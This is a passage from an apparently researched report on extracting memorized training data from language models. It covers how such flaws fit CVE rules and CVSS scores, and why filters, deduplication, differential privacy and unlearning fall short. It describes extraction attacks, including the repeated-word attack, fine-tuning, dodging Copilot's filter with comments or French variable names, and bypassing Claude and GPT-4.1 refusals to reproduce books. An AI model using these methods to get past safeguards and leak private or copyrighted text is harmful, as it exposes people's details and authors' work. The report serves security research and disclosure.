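| Books from fine-tuned models | Memorized text in the weights, reached by fine-tuning | None reported; Gemini already had an output filter | Empty replies from Gemini | The books in the weights, and long passages that the filter missed |
| Last layer of OpenAI models | API features that together revealed the scores | OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs | Less control over the model's choice of tokens | More expensive versions of the attack |
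| Hidden reasoning, August 2026 | Encrypted blocks that worked outside their original conversation | The vendors blocked the attack | In OpenAI's case, customers could no longer carry reasoning from one model to another | Blocks already posted online, and the gap in OpenAI's compaction feature |
| Hidden reasoning, October 2026 | OpenAI's compaction feature | OpenAI deployed an undisclosed fix | Unknown | A model that must still read its own reasoning |

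## Recording and scoring model flaws in vulnerability databases, 2024 to 2026

A CVE identifier gives vendors, customers and researchers one name for a software flaw. CWE classifies the weakness, and CVSS scores its severity. All three can partly accommodate training data extraction, but they were designed for products with numbered versions and fixes that remove the fault.

### The CVE rules on AI

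The CVE Program began discussing how to treat AI flaws in 2024. That August, its governing board heard that a working group was considering whether poor output from an AI product could count as a vulnerability (CVE Board, 2024). The group also asked how to record versions of a service that its maker updates every day. By January 2025, it was drafting a position for the board to review (CVE Board, 2025). In October, it presented a draft playbook for companies releasing products that use AI. The group told the board that most problems arose in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025).

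The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) have been in force since 25 August 2026 and apply to all technology. They bind CNAs, the organizations that assign identifiers. The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also include the broader definition from the CERT/CC staff's 2021 slides, which covers anything that allows a violation of a security policy.

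Several of the rules bear on extraction:

- A CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as AI or cloud computing.
- A service that runs only on its vendor's servers can have a record, which must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service".
- A CNA should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists.
- If a CNA still cannot decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign one.
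- A CNA should not assign one to a product that was never publicly available.

ChatGPT is a product under these rules, and releasing a private person's phone number is plausibly a loss of confidentiality, so the rules would allow a record for the repeated-word attack. The record would have to describe the chatbot, because OpenAI never released ChatGPT's base model.

### Who decides

The CNA whose scope best covers a product, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. OpenAI is the CNA for its own products. Its policy of 20 November 2025 covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality of its systems and data but excludes model "behavior or content", such as jailbreaks and hallucinations (OpenAI, 2025). Training data extraction could be covered or excluded. OpenAI had called Dropbox's findings training data extraction vulnerabilities, but reciting training data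 is also model behavior.

In practice, the matter is probably settled by another part of the policy, under which OpenAI generally assigns identifiers for software that it distributes but not for "server-side issues". This seems to conflict with the rule against deciding by type of technology. OpenAI could reply that it is deciding by whether customers have to do anything, and they don't have to install a fix that OpenAI applies to its own servers. The CVE rules give this some weight, since they recommend an identifier when a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. But a company that has built a product on GPT-3.5 does have a risk to assess, because a filter on OpenAI's servers leaves the memorized text in the weights.

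OpenAI's refusal would not be final. Once a vulnerability is public, the vendor loses its exclusive right to decide whether to assign an identifier if it has announced in advance that it will not assign one, declines to do so, or fails to answer within 72 hours. A Root, an organization that oversees a group of CNAs, must then decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

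A finder has less power to challenge a vendor's judgment during an embargo than after publication. If the vendor says that no vulnerability exists, the finder has to go through a formal dispute process. If the vendor accepts the vulnerability but will not assign it a CVE ID, the finder can ask a CNA of last resort to assign one. The same would apply to researchers who reported an extraction attack to OpenAI today.

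The furniture shop would have little role in this. Even if it were a CNA, the rules would require it to notify the AI company and let that company decide first, provided the AI company was also a CNA.

### One identifier or several

CNAs decide how many identifiers to assign by asking which problems a vendor could fix independently. If two conditions cause harm only in combination, they normally count as one vulnerability. The repeated-word attack needed both divergence and memorization, which suggests a single identifier. But the one-neuron edit that Yona and colleagues proposed stops divergence without removing memorized text, and deduplicating the training data reduces memorization without preventing divergence. Fine-tuning can also extract memorized text from a model that never diverges. These facts favor two identifiers, although the rules recommend one when a CNA is unsure.

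The rules do not settle whether Dropbox found a new vulnerability. A CNA may treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability or keep it under the existing identifier. However, a CNA could reject reports like Dropbox's because of a rule that the CVE Program clarified in the 2026 version. Under that rule, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" defense should not normally count as a vulnerability. Exceptions include a defense that is fundamentally ineffective and one whose implementation contains a specific vulnerability.

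A filter for repetitive prompts is inherently imperfect. Dropbox could argue that checking for one repeated token but not two was a specific mistake, but someone who bypassed the filter with a stranger prompt would have a weaker case. Applied to extraction, this rule would prevent a long series of records that each describe one more successful prompt. The rule would be reasonable only if the memorization behind those prompts had its own record. Otherwise, a vendor could exclude the memorization as model behavior and the prompts as ways around an imperfect filter.

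The rules for related products are also hard to apply to models. Products that share vulnerable code must share an identifier. If weights count as code, every application built on GPT-3.5 would share one, while GPT-4 would need another. A fine-tuned model is harder to classify, because fine-tuning changes the weights but can leave much of the memorized text intact. When a CNA is unsure whether products share the vulnerable code, it should assign them separate identifiers. Read literally, this rule could give every fine-tuned copy of a popular open model its own identifier for the same memorized paragraph.

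### The case for an identifier

Identifiers let defenders connect warnings, scanning tools and patches from different companies. In Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, a product manager at the security company Zafran argues that without an equivalent standard for AI, flaws are reported inconsistently and fixed unevenly. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* likewise calls for new AI vulnerability standards within established systems such as CVE. Both companies sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in better records, but their argument fits what happened in 2023. News reports and Dropbox's account disagree about when OpenAI began to filter repeated words, and a dated public record could have settled the question.

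A vulnerability record could also help a company that rents a model. A furniture shop with a chatbot, for example, could ask its supplier whether a named flaw affects the model behind the bot. At present, the shop would have to describe a research paper about the flaw, and the person who answered might not have read it.

### The case against

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that data memorization is an inherent statistical property of models, and that dealing with it is the application's job. The post proposes two tests for giving a model an identifier:

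1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA's answer to both questions is almost always no. It also compares models to SQL databases. When an attacker extracts data through SQL injection, the database has worked as designed, and the flaw is in the application that gave the attacker such free access. Nasr and colleagues also used SQL injection as a comparison, but to argue that OpenAI could not remove a vulnerability by blocking one prompt. NVIDIA places the flaw in the software around the model, while Nasr and colleagues place it in what the model has learned.

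NVIDIA's comparison leaves out that a chatbot rarely needs to hold a stranger's phone number, while a shop needs its customer database to hold addresses. The shop's programmers can also control who sees those addresses, but no application developer can put an access rule on one passage in a model's weights. NVIDIA's post lists differential privacy as a system-level defense, but the form that Carlini and colleagues tested works during training, so only the company that trains the model can use it.

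The second test is stronger. Every large language model memorizes something, so a record of that fact alone would be of little use. But some models leak far more memorized text than others. NVIDIA accepts that a model with a deliberately planted backdoor might deserve an identifier, because its weights are a distinct artifact that people can track. The weights of a model that leaks an unusual amount of private text are just as distinct.

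Another objection is that models behave partly at random. In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency suggested that AI developers use something like the CVE system for flaws in models. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* called this a bad recommendation, because CVE already produced too much noise and AI systems do not respond the same way every time. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) also see this randomness as a difference from software, and write that a problem in a machine-learning model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity.

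This makes a record harder to write, but not impossible. A finder can report how many prompts they sent and how many replies contained memorized text, as Nasr and colleagues did. The difficulty is agreeing on what rate warrants a record. One leaked phone number in ten million replies might be serious for its owner yet too rare for a vendor to reproduce.

### Affected and fixed versions

A customer who looks up a CVE record usually wants to know whether their version is affected and which version fixes the problem. CVE rules require a record to name at least one product that is or might be affected, and recommend listing fixed versions. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said customers already struggled to match records to their products because names were inconsistent and identifiers incomplete.

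A record for the repeated-word attack could list gpt-3.5-turbo as affected, but it could not list a version that lacks the memorized text, because OpenAI has not announced one. The rules allow dates in place of version numbers, so the record might list the API as accepting repeated multi-token strings until 29 January 2024. That would be accurate for the filter, but a customer could easily conclude that the model had been repaired. The date in the Proofpoint record was easy to misread in a similar way.

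The status of other models would be harder to fill in. A record can list a product as "unknown" and leave it that way if nobody has investigated. For most closed models, only the vendor could investigate properly. A record might therefore list one model as affected and many as unknown, with no fix.

AI companies face stricter demands when they report flaws in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* asks them to identify each affected product by a repository or download and to give the most usable version information they can, such as ranges of released versions. A chatbot that runs only on its maker's servers and changes without notice has no download by which to identify it.

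An identifier would be most useful for an attack that works on particular models and stops working on a known date, and least useful for memorization in general, which no current vendor can mark as fixed. Customers might still prefer a permanently open record to none, because it would remind them that a filter does not fix memorization.

### Choosing a weakness type

Each CVE record must state the type or cause of the vulnerability, preferably with an entry from CWE. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, in CWE version 4.20 (April 2026), lists four weaknesses specific to AI. They cover manipulated inputs to recognition systems, unchecked output, prompt injection and badly chosen settings for generating text. None describes memorization, so a CNA would have to adapt one of these entries or use a more general one.

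| Entry | What it covers | Fit with the repeated-word attack |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output | A product does not properly check a model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | Describes a missing filter, but not the memorized text |
| CWE-1427, the prompt injection entry | A model cannot tell a user's text from the developer's instructions | Poor, because the attack does not depend on confusing the two |
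| CWE-200, Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor | Someone receives sensitive information without authorization | Describes the harm, but not its cause |
| CWE-213, Exposure of Sensitive Information Due to Incompatible Policies | A product works as its developer's policy allows, but reveals what others consider sensitive | Close, if the developer considers the text acceptable to release |

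MITRE's *CWE-1426* discourages using that category for real vulnerabilities, although it might seem the natural choice. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, from another vulnerability database, shows only three records that cite CWE-1426, including one for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. CWE-1426 also supports NVIDIA's view of where the flaw lies, since it attributes the flaw to the product's failure to check what the model wrote.

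CWE-213 fits the exposure of personal details from training data. According to CIRCL's *Exposure of Sensitive Information Due to Incompatible Policies*, the entry applies when the exposure breaks the intended policies of other stakeholders, including people "whose information is being processed". CNAs may use it for real vulnerabilities, and 58 records cite it. But it assumes that the developer's own policy permits the exposure. An AI company that considers public web text fair to repeat would meet this condition. OpenAI may not, because it blocked the prompts and confirmed a vulnerability.

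MITRE acknowledges that attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses behind them. It also explains in its notes that CWE covers insecure behavior, whether it comes from code, configuration or data. By that definition, CWE could include an entry for memorization. CWE 5.0 makes such an entry easier to write. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), entries in this version, released on 28 October, can include the phase of AI development in which a weakness arises, which for memorization would usually be pre-training.

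Other catalogues mostly describe the attack or the harm. ATLAS, MITRE's collection of techniques for attacking AI systems, includes "LLM Data Leakage". NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US standards institute, classifies training data extraction as a privacy attack. The 2025 list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a security nonprofit, names the harm, "Sensitive Information Disclosure". These catalogues help a company plan tests and defenses, but they do not record whether a particular model has a given problem. AVID, however, accepts reports about particular systems. Longpre and colleagues found that its scope includes hazards as well as vulnerabilities, so a finder could report memorization there as a condition that might lead to harm. They also found that the classifications used by different reporting systems rarely translate into one another.

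### Scoring extraction with CVSS

A CVSS score depends on a few choices about the vulnerability. Suppose that an ordinary logged-in user can carry out an extraction attack over the internet, that nobody else has to do anything, and that the attack affects only confidentiality. In version 3.1, the base score is then the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

- **Impact** = 6.42 × C, where C is 0.22 for a low loss of confidentiality and 0.56 for a high one.
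- **Exploitability** = 8.22 × 0.85 × A × 0.62 × 0.85, where A is 0.77 if the attack is simple and 0.44 if it is complex. The other factors stand for network access, an ordinary account and the absence of any action by another person.

For a simple attack with a low loss, impact is about 1.41 and exploitability is about 2.84. Their sum, 4.25, rounds up to 4.3. If nothing confidential is lost, C is 0 and the rules set the score to 0, however easy the attack is.

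| Loss of confidentiality | Simple attack | Complex attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| High | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The same attack can therefore score from 0 to 6.5, and the largest difference comes from how an analyst treats text that was once on the public web. A vendor could argue that repeating public text reveals nothing confidential. That argument is persuasive for *The Raven* but much less so for a private person's phone number, which may have appeared only on one obscure page that has since disappeared.

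If the analyst accepts that confidential information leaked, "low" suits the repeated-word attack best. CVSS uses this level when the attacker obtains some restricted information but cannot control what it is, and the attack produced passages more or less at random. The fine-tuning attack let users choose which document to continue, so this argument for "low" would not apply to it. A single leaked password could justify "high", which covers a partial leak with direct and serious consequences.

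The attack's complexity is also open to interpretation. Most of what ChatGPT wrote after it diverged was nonsense, so an attacker could not rely on any one prompt. But an attacker who sent enough prompts could expect thousands of memorized passages. An analyst might call the attack complex if scoring a single prompt, but would probably call it simple if scoring the whole campaign.

CVSS has no field for how much text an attack extracts. If an analyst chose "low" and "simple" for the repetition attacks on both ChatGPT and Gemini, both would score 4.3, although ChatGPT leaked far more text per dollar spent. CVSS also has no separate field for how sensitive the data is, so an analyst can express sensitivity only through the three levels of confidentiality loss. An optional adjustment lets a customer rate how important confidentiality is to its own organization, but a company that rents a model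 doesn't know whose details are in the weights, and those people are often not its customers. Academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted severity assessments to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society, which a single number cannot do.

Another optional adjustment accounts for repairs. An official fix multiplies the score by 0.95 and a temporary fix by 0.96, so 4.3 would fall to 4.1 if OpenAI's filter counted as an official fix, or to 4.2 if it counted as a temporary one.

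## Attempts to remove memorized text from models, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's filters on repeated input and the proposed one-neuron edit against divergence each block one route to memorized text but leave the text in the weights. A vendor can also deal with the text more directly by stopping the model from outputting it, training the model to memorize less, trying to make the model forget it, or taking the model out of use. Few of these remedies could be completed within a 90-day embargo.

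### Filters on the output

An output filter compares what a model writes with an index of known text and blocks matches. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company added one to Copilot, its coding assistant, in June 2022. Users could choose to block suggestions that matched public code for 150 characters or more, ignoring spaces.

GitHub did not publish the details of its filter, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter one for the GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public. It works while the model is writing:

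1. The model proposes its next token.
2. The filter takes the last ten tokens, including the new one, and looks them up in an index of ten-token sequences from the training data.
3. If the sequence is there, the filter sets the new token's probability to zero, and the model has to choose another.

The index was a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a sequence stored in it but occasionally reports a sequence that isn't in it. The index for The Pile, an 800-gigabyte dataset, took up 1.6 gigabytes because the researchers left out sequences that were not repeated. Storing every sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. A vendor with its own training data could probably build such an index within 90 days.

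The filter blocked every sequence in its index, but the models still produced memorized text with small changes. When the filter blocked GPT-Neo's most likely token, the model often produced a close substitute, such as "&" for "and", then continued the memorized passage. It also changed punctuation or misspelled words. In a test without the filter, the researchers found up to twice as many close copies as exact ones, so a filter for exact matches could miss half of the memorized text in the worst case. They caution that their similarity measure sometimes overcounts close copies and sometimes undercounts them.

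Copilot's filter failed in the same way. The researchers gave Copilot the opening of a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, and it stopped before completing the function, as GitHub intended. When they put "#", Python's comment marker, in front of each line, Copilot wrote out the entire function as comments. When they gave the variables French names, it completed the function in French. Even without these changes to the prompt, Copilot's output sometimes got past the filter because it differed from the original in capitalization or spacing.

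Ippolito and colleagues shared their paper with GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it. If GitHub had blocked French variable names, Spanish ones would still have evaded the filter. The company's current documentation still describes a comparison of about 150 characters, now against an index of all public repositories on its site. GitHub reports that fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match. Some Copilot products cannot block matches and only show the user where similar code appears.

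Other companies use similar filters. Microsoft offers one that checks language model output for song lyrics, news articles, recipes and code, but its code index ends at 6 April 2023. Google Cloud lists "RECITATION" among the reasons Gemini may stop generating text. This safeguard blocked some passages when researchers extracted books from fine-tuned models.

These filters suit long passages of copyrighted text or code better than personal details. A street address is much shorter than 150 characters. The ten-token filter could catch some addresses, but its small index would omit one that appeared on a single web page. A vendor could block everything that looks like an address, but then the furniture shop's bot could not give customers the shop's address.

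### Removing duplicates before training

Each time a passage appears in training, the model's weights are adjusted to make that passage more likely. One appearance has a small effect, but a software license that appears on thousands of pages shifts the weights in the same direction thousands of times. Developers therefore remove repeated text from their datasets. This process, called deduplication, reduces the main cause of memorization, but Ippolito and colleagues note that a model may still memorize a passage that occurs only once.

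The Pythia models allow a direct test of deduplication, because their developers trained each size on The Pile both with and without it. Nasr and colleagues included both versions in their billion-token tests of open models.

| Model | Share of output that was memorized | Different sequences found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
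| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

For the model with 1.4 billion parameters (weights), deduplication raised the memorized share of the output by more than a quarter but lowered the estimated total of memorized passages by 5%. The memorized share counts a passage every time the model produces it, so a model that recited the same license thousands of times would have a high share even though it revealed very little. The estimated total counts each passage once and includes those the model has not yet produced.

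A vendor could therefore use the same experiment to report that deduplication had reduced or increased memorization. The reduction is less certain than the increase, because the estimated totals are loose lower bounds, as they were for ChatGPT. In the larger Pythia model, the two estimates differ by only 190 sequences.

Deduplication may have achieved so little here because it shrinks the dataset, so a developer who trains for the same length of time goes over the remaining text more often. The benefit could have been larger than average for passages that had been repeated hundreds of times. Deduplication has to come before training, so it cannot repair an existing model during an embargo.

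### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy, which prevented memorization in the canary experiments, has a precise definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single example, let M be the training method, which involves some randomness, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S:

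P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the example can affect the outcome.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google researchers trained with differential privacy from the start. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ is about one in nine billion. Suppose a model trained without a certain phone number would have a one in a million chance of completing it correctly. Since e² is about 7.4, adding one training example that contains the number could raise this chance to at most 7.4 in a million. The limit applies to the weights themselves, so it holds for any prompt and even if an attacker fine-tunes the model.

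In ordinary training, the developer combines the adjustments from a batch of examples. The VaultGemma team limited the size of each example's adjustment and added random noise to the total. The noise hides a detail from one example but not a pattern that appears in many. To keep the noise from overwhelming the useful patterns, the team used very large batches, of about 518,000 examples each, and trained on 2,048 of Google's specialized chips.

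The guarantee depends on what counts as one example. For VaultGemma, an example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Google's training data could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate example. By the standard rule for repeated examples, seven copies multiply ε by seven. The limit then becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is too weak to rule out memorization of the phone number. This is a worst case, and the real protection may be much better. Still, someone whose number appears on many pages has a weaker guarantee than someone whose number appears once.

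The team tested VaultGemma for discoverable memorization on about a million samples from its training data, using prompts and continuations of 50 tokens each. They found no exact copies and no near copies (up to 10% different). All of the earlier Gemma models they tested had memorized a detectable amount. This kind of test had missed most of what ChatGPT memorized, but it is more informative for VaultGemma, which is a base model and so has no alignment training that could hide memorized text.

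The model performs much worse than an ordinary one of its size. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.24, compared with 39.75 for Google's Gemma 3 1B. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 39.09 against 61.04. The two models differ in other ways, so private training may not explain the whole gap. A large drop on trivia is still expected, because an obscure fact may appear in only a few documents. Google estimated that private training produced models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

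At its release, VaultGemma was the largest open-weight model trained from scratch with differential privacy, but it was far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots. A vendor could save money by using differential privacy only for fine-tuning, but the VaultGemma team warns that this protects only the fine-tuning data and does not erase anything the model memorized in pre-training. To protect the pre-training data, a vendor would have to retrain the model from scratch, which would take much longer than 90 days.

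### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that tries to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain text. In an early attempt, Eldan and Russinovich, in *Who’s Harry Potter?*, tried to make one of Meta's Llama 2 models forget the Harry Potter books. The developer needs a forget set, which contains the text to remove, and usually a retain set of text that the model should still know. The main methods change the weights in different ways:

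- **Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training, so that the text in the forget set becomes less likely. It can easily damage the model's other abilities.
- **NPO** (negative preference optimization) also makes the unwanted answers less likely, but measures them against those of the original model, which makes the training more stable. SimNPO is a simpler version.
- **AltPO** (alternate preference optimization) penalizes the unwanted answers and rewards plausible alternatives.
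- **RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes how the model represents the forget set internally and tries to leave its other representations alone.

Unlearning takes far less time than retraining because it starts from the finished model. It is the only change to the weights that a vendor could plausibly make within 90 days. The vendor would still have to list everything to remove from the model and then show that the removal had worked.

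Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). They used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and TOFU, a benchmark of biographical questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained the model on all 200 authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of them, who accounted for 40 of the questions.

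Three of the methods seemed to work very well on the standard test, which compares the model's behavior on the forgotten questions with that of a model that never saw the answers. A score near 1 means the two are hard to tell apart. SimNPO scored 0.999, NPO and AltPO 0.919, and RMU 0.765.

The researchers then had another model write prompts designed to recover the answers. It used eight styles, such as role play, claims of authority and unfinished sentences, and reworded prompts that failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each reply revealed. The prompts succeeded in 87.5% of cases without any unlearning, compared with 84.3% against RMU, 75.3% against AltPO, 74.7% against SimNPO and 72.8% against NPO.

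Many of the prompts were simple. Direct questions with a phrase such as "based on your training data" worked in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases, depending on the method. Multiple-choice questions worked least often. Against RMU, prompts that asked the model to complete a text worked 95% of the time.

The recovery rates are probably too high. The judge counted any reply that scored above 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale as a recovery, and when a person checked ten replies, the judge was wrong about three. In one case, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored the reply 0.739.

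Some answers are also easy to guess. The researchers' main example is the model revealing Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, Kuwait City. They do not report how often the same prompts would succeed against a model that had never seen these authors, so it is unclear how much of the 84.3% is real recovery. A better piece of evidence is that, after AltPO, the model correctly stated that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, in almost the exact wording of the training data.

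The ranking of the methods may not hold for other models or data either. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* found RMU the easiest to defeat, whereas the earlier *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that it held up well. That earlier study used different models and tested knowledge of dangerous subjects rather than facts about invented people. Neither study tested private text that a model had memorized in pre-training.

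### Signs that the knowledge is still there

Prompts can show only that a model still gives an answer. Anthropic's researchers looked inside 23 models that developers had trained to forget how to hack computers, to find out what had happened to that knowledge, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. On an ordinary multiple-choice test, some of these models did little better than guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers instead of the letters A to D. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

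The researchers found that unlearning had hidden the answers in two ways. In some models, text about hacking disrupted the model's calculations. In others, including those modified with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the model seemed to compute the answer partway through its layers and then suppress it near the end. In a few models, restoring several dozen of the about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the answers.

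Further training can also bring knowledge back. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models treated with two older methods, gradient ascent and NPO, quickly recovered the forgotten facts when retrained on them, and it proposes a method that resists this better. An attacker who already has the facts gains little from such retraining. A 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger, which 凤凰网 also describes, is more worrying. They retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. An attacker who knew part of what a vendor had removed might therefore recover the rest through a fine-tuning service.

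Stronger unlearning can damage the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared nine methods on tests of hazardous biology and general knowledge, where guessing scores about 25%. The table shows two of the methods.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, biology | Llama 3.1 8B, general | Qwen3 32B, biology | Qwen3 32B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 66.3% | 81.5% | 80.8% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 64.3% | 83.0% | 81.8% |
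| LoKU+FILA | 23.4% | 25.6% | 82.9% | 82.0% |

On the Llama model, LoKU+FILA removed its knowledge of biology along with nearly everything else. RMU did much less damage. On the larger Qwen model, neither method had any useful effect, and the best of the nine lowered the biology score only to 74.5%. Different settings might work better on Qwen, but a vendor could not assume that a method that worked on one model would work on another.

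Vendors may have more success if they prepare for unlearning during training. TRAILS's *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory* describes a method that uses copies of the model saved during training. The developer calculates how the unwanted text changes the weights and subtracts that change from the finished model. The method did well on TOFU and on a benchmark that includes copyrighted books. However, Gupta and colleagues found that a model can do well on TOFU's standard test and still give the answers it was meant to forget when asked differently.

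Anthropic has experimented with storing chosen kinds of knowledge in separate groups of neurons that the developer can later remove. The company has not used this method in its products and is not sure it will. The method works better for broad subjects that a developer can name in advance, such as virology, than for a phone number that nobody knew was in the data.

### Retraining and withdrawal

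The surest way to remove a passage is to delete it from the training data and train a new model. This fails if the vendor misses a copy, and the new model will memorize other passages unless the vendor also changes how it trains. Retraining takes months and costs millions of dollars, according to IBM's *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content*. A vendor that learned of a leak would probably clean the data for its next model instead of retraining the current one, and rely on filters in the meantime.

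A vendor can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. This could take less than a day, and it blocks every extraction prompt. Customers who built products on the model would have to switch to another model, which may have memorized the same text if the vendor trained it on the same data. A withdrawal can be partial, as when Anthropic removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface.

Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. OpenAI could shut down GPT-3.5, but it cannot delete the copies of GPT-2 on other people's computers. Someone with the weights can run the model without a filter, fine-tune it, or restore individual neurons as Anthropic's researchers did. IBM points out that flaws in an open model also carry over to models that other developers build from it.

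Deduplication and differential privacy protect every copy of an open model, but only if the developer applies them before release. An embargo could still give companies that use the model time to add filters to their products. It would do much less for a person whose address is in the weights, because anyone who kept a copy can still search it after the embargo ends.

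## Books extracted from four production models, and the law, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's filters for repeated words looked for strange prompts. Asking a chatbot to continue a story is an ordinary request, so a company has to rely on the model's refusals and on output filters to stop it from reproducing someone else's book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested these safeguards on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3. Unlike the researchers who recovered books by fine-tuning, they used the models as the companies offered them and in a few cases recovered nearly a whole book.

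### From an opening sentence to a whole book

The researchers ran their experiments between mid-August and mid-September 2025. For each book and model, they did the following:

1. They gave the model the first part of a short opening passage, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue the text exactly.
2. They checked whether the reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the rest of that passage. If it did not, they stopped.
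3. They then asked the model to continue, over and over, until it refused, reached the end or used up a fixed number of requests.
4. They joined the replies together and compared them with the book.

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, but Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. For the first Harry Potter book, bypassing GPT-4.1's safeguards took about 20 times as many attempts as bypassing Claude's.

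The researchers supplied no text from the book beyond its opening words, which answers Cooper's objection to tests in which a chatbot merely repeats text from the prompt. As a check, they also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, long after the companies had collected the models' training data, and all four models failed at the first step.

### Measuring the recovered text

A model that recites a long book makes small mistakes, so a test for exact copies would miss most of what it has memorized. A test that counts every short match would include phrases that any writer might use. Ahmed and colleagues therefore measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that a model reproduces in order and in long, closely matching passages:

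near-verbatim recall = matching words in long passages ÷ words in the book

A program finds these passages by first looking for runs of identical words. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words.

Suppose a story is 1,000 words long. The model reproduces the first 90 words, gets one word wrong and reproduces the next 60. It then invents a scene, reproduces 40 words from later in the story and invents the rest. The program joins the first two runs into a 150-word passage, leaving out the wrong word. It discards the 40-word run because it is too short and too far from the others. Near-verbatim recall is 150 ÷ 1,000, or 15%, although the model reproduced 190 words of the story.

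The 100-word minimum is more than twice the length Nasr and colleagues required. It makes a false claim of memorization very unlikely but also leaves out some text the model had memorized.

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Safeguards bypassed first | Longest passage | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
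| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | 821 words | $1.37 |

Even 4.0% of this book is about 3,200 words. Claude also reproduced at least 94% of each of three other books: George Orwell's *1984*, which is still under copyright in the United States, and the older *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

These results were exceptions. The researchers tried 11 books under US copyright, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less. Extraction of *The Duchess War*, a romance, failed at the first step with every model. The researchers chose mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was known to have memorized heavily, so they would probably have recovered less of an average book.

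Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers adjusted the settings separately for each model to recover as much text as they could. Changing two settings for Gemini made a large difference to how much of Harry Potter they recovered. A low figure also does not mean that a model has memorized little. GPT-4.1's figure of 4.0% is low partly because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started again at the beginning of each chapter, they recovered more text, though this also required giving the model more of each book.

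### Four notices and no fix

On 9 September 2025, the researchers told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their results and said they would wait 90 days before publishing. They cited Project Zero's policy, as Nasr and colleagues had in 2023. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice.

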